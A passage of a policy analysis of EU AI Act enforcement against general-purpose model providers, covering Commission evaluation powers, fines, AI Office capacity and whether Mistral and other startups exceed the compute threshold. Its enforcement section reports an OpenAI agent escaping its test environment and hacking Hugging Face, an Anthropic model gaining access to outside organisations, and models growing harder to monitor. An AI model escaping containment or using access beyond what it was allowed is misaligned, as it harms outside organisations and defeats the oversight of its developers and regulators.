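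If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to bring its documentation, copyright policy or training summary into line with the Act. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

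The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requiring anything. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This is probably the cheapest way for a startup to settle a case, provided it can keep its commitments. The Commission can reopen the case if the company breaks them.

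Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026 that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These measures work less well on an open model, because the provider can't take back downloaded copies.

### Access to the parameters and source code

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, sets out the details of an evaluation. The Commission can ask for access to a model's parameters, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission's testers may need to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. They can have every level of access that the provider's employees have, and the Commission can require the provider to switch off logs that would record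 what the testers do.

The Commission can also set minimum standards for the speed and capacity of the access. The computation should be affordable. If the testers ran 10 billion tokens through the hypothetical startup's 100-billion-parameter model, they would use about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or some 5,600 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at 10% utilisation. At $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $14,000. The engineers' time is likely to cost more, since a team of 40 may have only two or three people who can set up this kind of access.

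A startup that hosts its model in another company's data centre can give the Commission only the access that its hosting contract allows. The startup would be wise to negotiate this access before the Commission asks, because the decision requesting access sets a deadline and the startup can be fined for missing it.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider their ties to the provider and its competitors, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months, and check their security arrangements. The provider can raise concerns about an expert's independence. These safeguards matter to a small company whose main asset is its model's parameters, because an expert who recently worked for a rival would see how the model works.

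### Interim measures

The European Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The evidence must point to a breach at first sight (a prima facie finding), and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The order can keep the model off the market, and the implementing regulation doesn't limit how long it can last.

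An order to take a model off the market could cost a company with only one product more than any fine. A startup with an annual turnover of €60 million, all from selling one model in the EU, would lose €5 million in sales for each month off the market. After three months it would have lost €15 million, the most the Commission could fine it. A large laboratory could keep selling its other models in the meantime.

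A startup might challenge the legal basis of such an order. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission have a model restricted or withdrawn, but it doesn't mention urgent orders based on a prima facie finding. That power appears in the implementing regulation, which the Commission itself adopted to set out detailed arrangements. The Commission could reply that an interim order is just a faster use of a power it already has. No court appears to have considered the point.

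### Three weeks to answer

Before it fines a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to respond. The written reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes that only contain evidence, and the Commission can ignore anything that arrives late. A provider can ask before the deadline for more time, but it must give reasons, and the Commission considers whether the delay would harm the investigation.

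The provider has no right to see the Commission's file until it receives the findings. It then gets the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. Normally, only a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the provider can see the full file, and they may not show the documents to the company's staff. A startup's founders may therefore have to rely on an outside expert's judgement of evidence about their own model. A startup may also spend the first of its three weeks finding a law firm and consultants, which a large company probably already has on call.

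A startup can also remain at risk of a fine long after a breach ends. The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine, but each investigative step, including a request for information, restarts the five years. The overall limit is ten years, plus any time the case spends in court. If a startup ends a breach on 1 March 2027, the Commission normally has until 1 March 2032. A request for information on 1 March 2031 would extend that to 1 March 2036, and further steps could extend it to 1 March 2037. Anyone who buys the startup in the meantime would have to allow for the risk of a fine.

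### What a fine could cost

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a startup with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million. News reports often give only the percentage. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) does this, while *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) gives both limits.

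The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. A startup with a turnover of €60 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, a quarter of its turnover, because 3% would be only €1.8 million. The 3% limit applies only when turnover exceeds €500 million.

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine under Article 101 | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
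| €5 million | €150,000 | €15 million | 300% |
| €60 million | €1.8 million | €15 million | 25% |
| €150 million | €4.5 million | €15 million | 10% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |

EU competition law caps fines at 10% of a company's turnover, partly to keep them in proportion to its size. For a company with a turnover below €150 million, the maximum fine under Article 101 of the AI Act is more than 10% of its turnover.

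The fixed amount is there because an AI laboratory can raise a billion euros before it sells much. If its turnover were €5 million, a limit of 3% would be €150,000, about the cost of one engineer, and a laboratory with no turnover could not be fined at all. But the fixed amount also applies to a startup that has raised very little.

The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A startup that estimated its training compute carefully but was slightly wrong would have a reasonable defence, unlike one that never made an estimate.

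### Does the lower ceiling for small companies apply?

Article 99 of the Act covers fines on companies that make or use AI systems. For SMEs, including startups, it caps fines at the percentage or the fixed amount, "whichever thereof is lower", instead of whichever is higher. If the same cap applied under Article 101, the startup with €60 million in turnover could be fined at most €1.8 million.

The Article 99(6) concession doesn't apply to fines under Article 101, because it covers only "each fine referred to in this Article" and Article 101 has no equivalent. The European Union didn't add one in the 2026 Omnibus, even though it extended the Article 99 concession to small mid-caps, so it is hard to argue that the gap is an oversight that a court should fill.

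The principle of proportionality protects small providers. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the provider has made, including under the Code. The fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Under Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a penalty must not be disproportionate to the offence. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

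In practice, the maximum fine should be reserved for serious breaches. A startup that notifies the Commission three weeks late but has tested its model well should be fined far less than €15 million. A startup that hid a dangerous test result might be fined close to that amount, whatever its size.

It is less clear how much a startup's finances would affect its fine. Article 99 lists the company's size and turnover among the factors that determine a fine, and the amended text requires national governments to consider the "economic viability" of SMEs and small mid-caps. Article 101 includes neither provision. A startup could still argue that a fine that would bankrupt it is larger than deterrence requires, and the Commission would probably be reluctant to shut down a European AI company over missing documentation. But the Commission has not yet fined anyone under Article 101, so there is no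 precedent. The rules do allow the Commission to give a company time to pay.

### A startup that also sells its own AI system

When a startup sells a chatbot built on its own model, the AI Office usually supervises the chatbot too, but under different rules. Breaches involving the chatbot are subject to the fines in Article 99(3) to (7), which have lower ceilings for smaller companies.

The same startup can therefore face very different maximum fines for different breaches. A startup with a turnover of €60 million and fewer than 250 staff, for example, would be either an SME or a small mid-cap, depending on its balance sheet. Its maximum fine would be €1.8 million if its chatbot failed to tell users that they were talking to a machine, but €15 million if it failed to publish a summary of its model's training data.

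In other respects the rules for AI systems are tougher. AI Office staff can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its employees and seal rooms. Articles 91 to 93 give the office no such powers over models. The AI Office can also make a company that breaks the rules pay for the investigation, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until it complies. For the startup in the example, that is about €8,200 a day.

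Information from an inspection may be used only for the purposes of the Act. Since the Act also covers models, this limit doesn't appear to stop the AI Office from using documents it finds while inspecting a chatbot in a case about the model the chatbot runs on.

The procedural rules for these cases are newer. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft on 12 October 2026. Like the rules for models, the draft provides access to the file through outside advisers and sets a five-year time limit on fining that investigative steps can restart. The Commission planned to adopt it by the end of the year.

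### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's first formal requests, dated 24 August, were each titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that they were less simple than the title suggests. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked companies how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission didn't send these questions to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some.

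The Commission also asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the requests went to "dizaines d'entreprises" (dozens of companies).

Over the summer, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. In October the AI Office sent both companies requests about the incidents after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November, Uuk said the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, whether they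 affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. Stanciuc reports that the Commission told Bloomberg it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

These cases would test whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, a question that *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised in October. Lawyers dispute that it does, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research, but Stanciuc reports that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission is right, a startup could be fined over a model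 it hasn't sold to anyone.

No startup is publicly known to have received a request. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only recipients publicly named, and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it. But the copyright requests very probably reached some small companies, because fewer than 30 large companies make general-purpose models. A startup's first letter from the AI Office is therefore more likely to be about a missing document than a dangerous capability.

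### How closely can the AI Office watch small providers?

The *New York Times* reported in September 2026 that the AI Office's safety unit had about 40 people. That is roughly three for each of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list of models above the threshold. If the number of such models reaches 306 by the end of 2028, the top of the Centre for the Governance of AI's projected range, a unit of the same size would have seven or eight models per person.

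The Omnibus gave the AI Office more work, including supervising AI systems on very large online platforms. It also added a promise of "adequate resources", but without a figure and subject to the EU's normal budget procedure. Outside experts can do some of the testing, but AI Office staff still have to choose them and act on their findings.

With so few people, the AI Office depends heavily on providers, learning of most models from their notifications and of most risks from their reports. The open letter that Uuk summarises asks EU leaders to follow up the information requests with every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Forty people would struggle to do that with more than a few companies at once.

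The AI Office therefore seems unlikely to scrutinize a small provider closely for now. It has to prepare two possible cases against leading laboratories, both of which can afford to contest every point. Spending months testing a startup's model would take staff away from models that are probably more dangerous.

Forms of scrutiny that take less work are more likely. Anyone can see whether a company has published its training summary, and a case about a missing one needs no testing. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, as Mätzler notes. An unhappy customer or former employee can draw the office's attention to a startup it would never have picked out itself. A serious incident would also draw its attention, as happened with OpenAI and Anthropic.

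This arrangement gives startups little incentive to be honest about their models. A startup that stays silent may go unnoticed, but notifying the Commission puts it on the AI Office's list. If the hypothetical startup that spends $1.2 million a year on compliance skipped that work and had a 2% chance each year of a €5 million fine, its expected fine would be €100,000 a year. Even with the maximum fine, the chance would have to be around 7% a year for breaking the rules to cost as much as following them.

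The calculation leaves out the loss of market access, which could end the company, and the loss of customers and investors once a breach became public. It also leaves out the harm an untested model might do to other people. But it suggests that raising the chance of detecting breaches, for instance through independent checks on compute use, would do more to make small providers comply than raising the fine.

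## Are Mistral and other startups covered?

Mistral very probably has to meet the systemic-risk obligations. Epoch AI estimates that two of its 2024 models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and Mistral's disclosures about the hardware used for its newest model, Mistral Large 4, suggest the same. Mistral does not appear to have published a compute figure for any of these models or said whether it has notified the Commission. On the available evidence, no other European startup has clearly trained a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Several Chinese and North American startups have or may have, and the rules apply to them if they offer those models in the EU.

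### Mistral's models before Large 4

The larger a model is, the less training data it takes to reach 10^25 FLOP. For a mixture-of-experts model, size here means only the parameters it uses for each token.

| Model | Released | Parameters used per token | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | Probable position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | 14 trillion | Above |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | 41 billion | 41 trillion | Below |
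| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 128 billion | 13 trillion | Uncertain |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | 49 billion | 34 trillion | Above |

Mistral Large 2 is the clearest case. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model would fall below the threshold only if that estimate were more than double the true figure. Mistral put both Large 2 and the original Mistral Large on the market before August 2025, so it has until 2 August 2027 to comply for both models. By then Large 2 will be three years old, and Mistral may prefer to withdraw it.

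Large 3 is probably below the threshold of 10^25 operations. heise's *Mistral 3* reports that Mistral trained it on around 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100. At 35% of that speed, the chips would perform 5.4 × 10^24 operations in two months and would need about 112 days to reach the threshold. Reaching it would also take 41 trillion tokens of training data, which is unlikely because most developers have reported using less. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models.

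Medium 3.5 may be closer to the threshold than Large 3. According to LabIndex's *Mistral Medium 3.5*, it is a dense model with 128 billion parameters, so each token takes about three times as much computation as in Large 3. It would cross the threshold if trained on 13 trillion tokens. Mistral hasn't disclosed how many it used, but its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for a much smaller model, Ministral 3 8B, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. If Medium 3.5 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its total training compute would be 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP.

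It is also unclear when the duties began for Medium 3.5. Mistral lists it as a "Model Version" in the same family as Medium 3, which was released in May 2025. Mistral also uses that label for the version of Large 3 that it derived from the base model. If Medium 3.5 comes from the same pre-training run as Medium 3, the two count as one model under the guidelines, and Mistral has until August 2027 to comply. If Mistral pre-trained Medium 3.5 separately, the duties have applied since its release at the latest.

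Both pages classify the models as "General Purpose AI Model" and don't mention systemic risk. This is weak evidence that Mistral places them in the lower tier. The label would be accurate either way, because a systemic-risk model is also a general-purpose model.

### Is Large 4 above the threshold?

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and released the parameters on 29 October. Mistral's documentation gives 1.05 trillion parameters in total, with 49 billion active. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports 52 billion active parameters if the layers that convert text into numbers and back are included. With the higher count, the model would cross the threshold after training on 32 trillion tokens instead of 34 trillion.

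The size of the dataset is unknown, so training compute is better estimated from the hardware. Mistral says it trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres. Each GPU has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. (Nvidia often advertises twice that speed, but this relies on a shortcut for calculations with many zeros, which large training runs rarely use.) At 35% of peak speed, the cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 35 days.

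Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*, reports that training took two months, which would put total training compute at about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. But Deutscher (2026), in *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap*, writes that the company didn't specify how long the run took. The estimates below show how much the total depends on the assumptions.

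| Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 3,800 GPUs for 60 days at 20% of peak | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| 3,800 GPUs for 60 days at 35% of peak | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 3,800 GPUs for 60 days at 50% of peak | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 7,600 GPUs for 60 days at 35% of peak | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| 20 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| 40 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 |

The table includes a row with 7,600 GPUs because accounts of the hardware differ. Deutscher describes 3,800 chips that each combine two GPUs with a central processor, which would double the estimate. The reported power use makes this less likely. Stanciuc puts it at about 10 megawatts, or 2.6 kilowatts for each of 3,800 GPUs, which is plausible if it includes networking and cooling. With 7,600 GPUs, it would be 1.3 kilowatts each, little more than a Blackwell GPU can draw on its own.

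The main reason to doubt the figure of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP is that a model with 49 billion active parameters would have to process about 59 trillion tokens to use that much compute, far more than Qwen3 was trained on. Mistral may have achieved well under 35% of peak speed, or the cluster may have spent part of the two months on other work. On the other hand, training with 8-bit numbers would double the peak speed and allow a higher total.

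Reinforcement learning probably makes little difference to the total. Deutscher reports that the model generated 33 billion tokens a day in its attempts at tasks, and that Mistral trained on just under half of them. Generating the tokens would take about 3 × 10^21 FLOP a day, and training on that share would take about 5 × 10^21. The three extra weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and the release of the parameters would add about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 2% of the threshold. Synthetic data could matter more. If Mistral had used a model of the same size to generate 10 trillion tokens of private training data, that would add 10^24 FLOP.

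Large 4 is therefore more likely than not above the threshold, though it could be slightly below. Mistral would have known at least roughly which was true before training began. A two-month run that ended before the October preview must have started by early August. If Mistral expected to cross the threshold, it had to notify the Commission by late August.

Cornelißen reports that Mistral plans to publish a detailed technical report. A token count or chip-hours figure would settle most of the uncertainty. The public summary of training content probably wouldn't, because the template's highest option for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", which covers a model trained on 15 trillion as well as one trained on 59 trillion.

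### What Mistral has disclosed about compliance

Mistral signed the Code in July 2025, according to Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*, and its signature covers the safety chapter. If Large 4 is a systemic-risk model, Mistral has committed to a safety framework, outside evaluations and a Model Report.

As of early December 2026, Mistral does not appear to have published any of these for Large 4, and no notification or rebuttal from the company is publicly known. This doesn't show that Mistral has broken the rules, because notifications and Model Reports go to the AI Office and the Code doesn't always require public summaries. A public summary still seems useful for an open model with strong hacking skills, since companies that run their own copies have to manage the risks themselves.

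Mistral's compliance with the lower-tier duties is easier to see. When it launched Large 3, Mistral pointed customers to technical documentation on its AI Governance Hub. The training summary for Ministral 3 8B lists Mistral Small 3.1 as its parent model.

Mistral's record on voluntary disclosure is weaker. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave the company no points for disclosing Medium 3's training compute, hardware, length of training or dataset size. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, a description of Large 3 for developers, lists the training data as "Undisclosed". Mistral has since revealed more about its hardware, which is why outsiders can estimate the compute for Large 4.

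The tests Mistral has described for Large 4 only partly match what the Code requires. When it released the preview, Mistral said that cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities would test a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. Giving outsiders a less restricted version fits the Code well. But any developer could already use the preview through Mistral's interface, so it counts as a release, and outside evaluation should normally come before that. Mistral also released the parameters only 17 business days after the preview, whereas under the Code 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations. Mistral may have arranged earlier tests that it hasn't mentioned.

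The date of the preview also determines when the Model Report was due. If Large 4 is in the upper tier, Mistral had to submit the report by 6 October, or by 27 October if it sent an interim version first. It would have had to consider an update almost immediately, because the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, rose from 28% to 41% between the preview and the release.

### What Mistral wants changed

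In 2023 Mistral argued against regulating models at all, but its current demands are more modest. In an April 2026 policy paper, it asks the EU to "define systemic-risk thresholds" for general-purpose models, clarify the documentation requirements, and apply new rules only once the relevant guidelines and standards are available.

The first demand is odd, because the Act already sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Mistral may mean that this figure is outdated, or that the Commission should say how much risk or capability is too much. The paper doesn't propose a number. Raising the compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP would help Mistral directly, since even the highest estimate for Large 4 in the table above is about a third of that.

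Mistral also wants developers of general-purpose models to have access to EU-level regulatory sandboxes, including for testing in real-world conditions. This could help a small developer test a model under supervision before release. It would be most useful for a company that can't find or afford outside evaluators, a problem the Code leaves largely unsolved.

### Could Mistral rebut the presumption for Large 4?

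Mistral could argue that Large 4 is well behind the most advanced models. Independent tests support this for general ability and coding, but the company's own marketing makes it much harder to argue this about cybersecurity.

| Test | Large 4 | Highest score in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (general ability) | 26 | 59 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 19.7% | 46% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
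| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 41% | 67% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | 51% | 57% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, open models only) |
| CyberGym-E2E (finding, reproducing and patching flaws) | 79% | 79% (tied with MiMo-V2.6-Pro, open models only) |

At the preview, Mistral called Large 4 "one of the world's strongest AI models for cybersecurity" and placed it among the top five worldwide on the Cyber Index. It also reported that the model had the highest score of any on one test in the index, and a 93% success rate on 40 exercises from security competitions. Three weeks later, Mistral published a chart in which the finished model ranked third among open models, behind two from China. The Commission would still be entitled to ask how a model with these results could present no systemic risk from cyberattacks.

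Mistral has a reasonable response to the ranking. It acknowledges that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on the test that Large 4 won because they refuse the task. The ranking therefore partly measures how willing a model is to help. If the leading closed models are much better at hacking when unrestricted, Large 4 may be further behind than fifth place suggests. Mistral could support this by comparing Large 4 with less restricted versions of those models, if their developers gave it access.

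Even so, Article 52(2) requires the provider to show that the model presents no systemic risks, and a model can be some way behind the leaders and still help attackers. Cornelißen reports that Mistral has admitted seeing signs, since the preview, that the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier. Some customers already use Large 4 for automated penetration testing, in which agents look for ways into the customer's own software (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), and the same skills work on other people's software.

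Mistral couldn't rely on the model's safeguards either. It reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it has measured among open models. But the Commission doesn't accept this kind of evidence, and anyone with the parameters can train the refusals away. Cornelißen adds that Mistral plans to strengthen the safeguards in the coming months, but companies that run their own copies will benefit only if they download the new version.

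A rebuttal could also go out of date quickly. Mistral says the gains from reinforcement learning continue to accelerate. A rebuttal based on scores from the preview would have been out of date three weeks later, when Mistral released the parameters, and the company might have had to notify the Commission again. A rebuttal for Large 4 would therefore probably fail. One for Large 2 would have a better chance because that model is older, weaker and less able to work on its own, although Article 52 has providers submit such arguments with a notification.

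If it turned out that Large 4 was trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, Mistral would not need a rebuttal, but the Commission could still designate the model. Large 4 has cyber skills, can use tools and work as an agent, and probably has many business users, which are the strengths that would make a small model a candidate under Annex XIII. The AI Office could also investigate Large 4 more easily than most models because the office can download it.

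### How the licences affect Mistral's duties

The Act treats Mistral's models differently depending on their licences. Large 3 has the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, change and redistribute it. If it is below the compute threshold, it should qualify for the open-source exemption. Mistral also sells access to Large 3 through its own platform, but this doesn't remove the exemption as long as people can get the model elsewhere for free.

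Large 4 would not qualify for the open-source exemption even if it were below the threshold, because its licence restricts commercial use. Cornelißen describes the licence as an adapted version of the permissive MIT licence that requires companies selling access to hosted models to get a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. Mistral therefore has to keep the full technical documentation for Large 4 and supply documentation to the businesses that build on it, whether the model is above or below the threshold.

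The research licence for Large 2 also doesn't qualify for the exemption, because it doesn't allow commercial use. LabIndex describes the licence for Medium 3.5 as another modified MIT licence, so whether it qualifies would depend on what Mistral changed.

Open release reduces one of the upper-tier duties, the Code's security commitment. For Large 4, that commitment ended when Mistral published the model's parameters on 29 October. Until then, Mistral had to protect the parameters from theft unless it could show that a more capable model was already available to download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a possible example because it scores higher on general ability and on the Cyber Index, but Large 4 leads it in some coding tests.

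Mistral would have more difficulty using one of those Chinese models as a reference to show that Large 4 is "similarly safe or safer" and so avoid outside evaluators. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, is too new to qualify by age, and it probably hasn't gone through the Code's full risk assessment because DeepSeek hasn't signed the Code.

Mistral says it will use Large 4 as the foundation for a new generation of specialised models. If they come from the same pre-training run, they would also be in the upper tier, and small models that Mistral distils from Large 4 might be too.

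Other companies that retrain Large 4 also need to know whether it is a systemic-risk model, because the fallback limit under the one-third rule is a hundred times higher if it is. They would have a clear limit if Mistral published the model's training compute.

### Is Mistral still a small company?

Mistral is very probably no longer an SME. Mistral's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands* dates the company's 100th employee to 30 September 2024 but gives no later headcount and no annual turnover. If the workforce had only doubled each year since then, it would have reached about 400 by autumn 2026, which is above the SME limit of 250 but below the small mid-cap limit of 750.

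Mistral's acquisitions add to the count. systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI* reports that Mistral agreed to buy Koyeb, a French cloud company, in February 2026 and acquired the Austrian startup Emmi AI in May. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines and Mistral's best-known corporate investor, took about 11% of the company in September 2025, but that stake is too small for ASML's own figures to count.

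Mistral's assets must be far above the limits for both an SME and a small mid-cap. IntuitionLabs reports that in March 2026 the company borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips for a site near Paris. Mistral could therefore meet the financial test only through its turnover, which would have to be no more than €50 million for an SME or €150 million for a small mid-cap. At an assumed rate of 8%, interest on that loan alone would be $66 million a year. A company that borrows this much presumably expects much higher sales, so even small mid-cap status looks doubtful.

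Under the EU's definition of an SME, a growing company loses that status only after exceeding the limits for two financial years in a row. If Mistral first exceeded them in 2025, it could remain an SME until it closes its 2026 accounts.

Without either status, Mistral would lose the option of a less detailed Model Report and have to set up the Code's full structure for managing risk. This is a minor cost for a company with billions of euros in funding. Its duties to test and secure its models would stay the same, as would the rule on maximum fines.

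Whether Mistral is covered depends more on its new chips than on its headcount. If all 13,800 chips ran at 35% of peak speed, they would perform 10^25 operations, the present threshold, in about ten days. Mistral's next large model will almost certainly exceed that threshold.

### Other European developers

No other European startup appears on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Few European startups disclose their training compute, but the sizes of their models give a rough indication of it.

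| Developer | Model | Evidence | Probable position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domyn (Italy) | Colosseum, 355 billion parameters | Would cross at 4.7 trillion tokens if dense | Uncertain |
| ETH Zurich and partners (Switzerland) | Apertus, 70 billion parameters | About 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for 15 trillion tokens | Below, but near |
| Black Forest Labs (Germany) | FLUX.2, 32 billion parameters | Would cross after about 13 billion images | Well below |
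| Aleph Alpha (Germany) | Pharia-1, 7 billion parameters | Would cross at 238 trillion tokens | Far below |

After Mistral, Domyn (formerly iGenius) is the startup most likely to be covered. Its Colosseum model is dense and has 355 billion parameters, so training it on even a modest dataset would exceed the compute threshold. Domyn has signed the Code, but it isn't clear whether Colosseum was ever trained on that much data, or whether Domyn built it on another developer's model. If Domyn did build on another model, the one-third rule would apply.

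Public research institutions developed Apertus, but it is a useful comparison for startups because its developers have published the size of the model and its dataset. Its training compute is about 63% of the threshold. A startup that trained a model of the same size on 24 trillion tokens would cross the threshold.

Black Forest Labs makes image generators, which the guidelines count as general-purpose models. The estimate in the table assumes about 4,000 tokens per image and counts an image again each time it is used in training. The company hasn't disclosed its compute, and video models could need much more compute than image models. Still, the company would have to train on a much larger scale to reach 10^25 FLOP.

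Aleph Alpha lobbied against the rules alongside Mistral in 2023, but its published models are too small to be affected by them. Its 7-billion-parameter model would need seven times as much data as Large 4 to reach the threshold. The lower tier's duties are the ones that matter for Aleph Alpha and the smaller European signatories of the Code.

### Startups from outside Europe

Chinese developers of open models are the largest group of foreign startups with models on the EU market. None of them was on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026, so they have to show compliance by other means.

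Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has the highest estimate among them, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Its newer models use a mixture-of-experts design and may have needed less compute. Zhipu reports that GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Mistral offers the successor, GLM-5.3, to customers alongside Large 4, so the model is clearly available in the EU. Zhipu remains its provider, since it released the model under its own name.

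Moonshot's Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, based on 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three times as many total parameters and has probably crossed the threshold, but confirming this would require Moonshot's training figures. Releasing the parameters openly may not reduce the company's paperwork much. Cornelißen reports that Moonshot's licence for the earlier Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from companies with group revenue above $20 million, a condition that rules out the open-source exemption.

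DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a third of the threshold. The company's V4 models are more recent and may exceed it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats Large 4 on general ability and on the Cyber Index, so the Commission could consider designating it regardless of its compute.

Among North American startups, Inflection AI has two models almost exactly at the threshold. Both date from before August 2025, so the 2027 deadline would apply if the company offers them in the EU. Cohere, a Canadian company that has signed the Code, released Command A, which has 111 billion parameters, in March 2025. The model would have crossed the threshold if it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, but Cohere hasn't published how many it used.

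Reflection AI, an American startup, competes with Mistral and the Chinese laboratories with an open model called Beam. Beam scores 34% on the Cyber Index, well below Large 4, and its training compute is not public. If that compute is above the threshold, Reflection would have a better case for a rebuttal than Mistral, at least on cybersecurity. Cursor's Composer 2.5 may also be above the threshold, but Cursor now belongs to SpaceX.

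### Laboratories that have released nothing in the EU

Some well-funded laboratories train large models without selling them. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever and two others founded in the United States in 2024, said at its launch that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. A company with this plan can train a model using far more than 10^25 FLOP without having to notify the Commission, because it isn't placing the model on the EU market.

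An American or Chinese lab can also sell its model at home and keep it out of Europe, as long as its terms clearly exclude the EU.

A laboratory based in the EU has fewer ways to avoid the rules. It can train a model purely for research, but the exemption for internal use doesn't cover a systemic-risk model that it uses in its own business. It also has to decide early whether to release the model, because the Article 55 duties begin with pre-training. A startup that changes its mind a year later can't go back and assess the risks of a training run that has finished. The possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may show whether the Commission can act when a model escapes before release, which would matter most to such laboratories.
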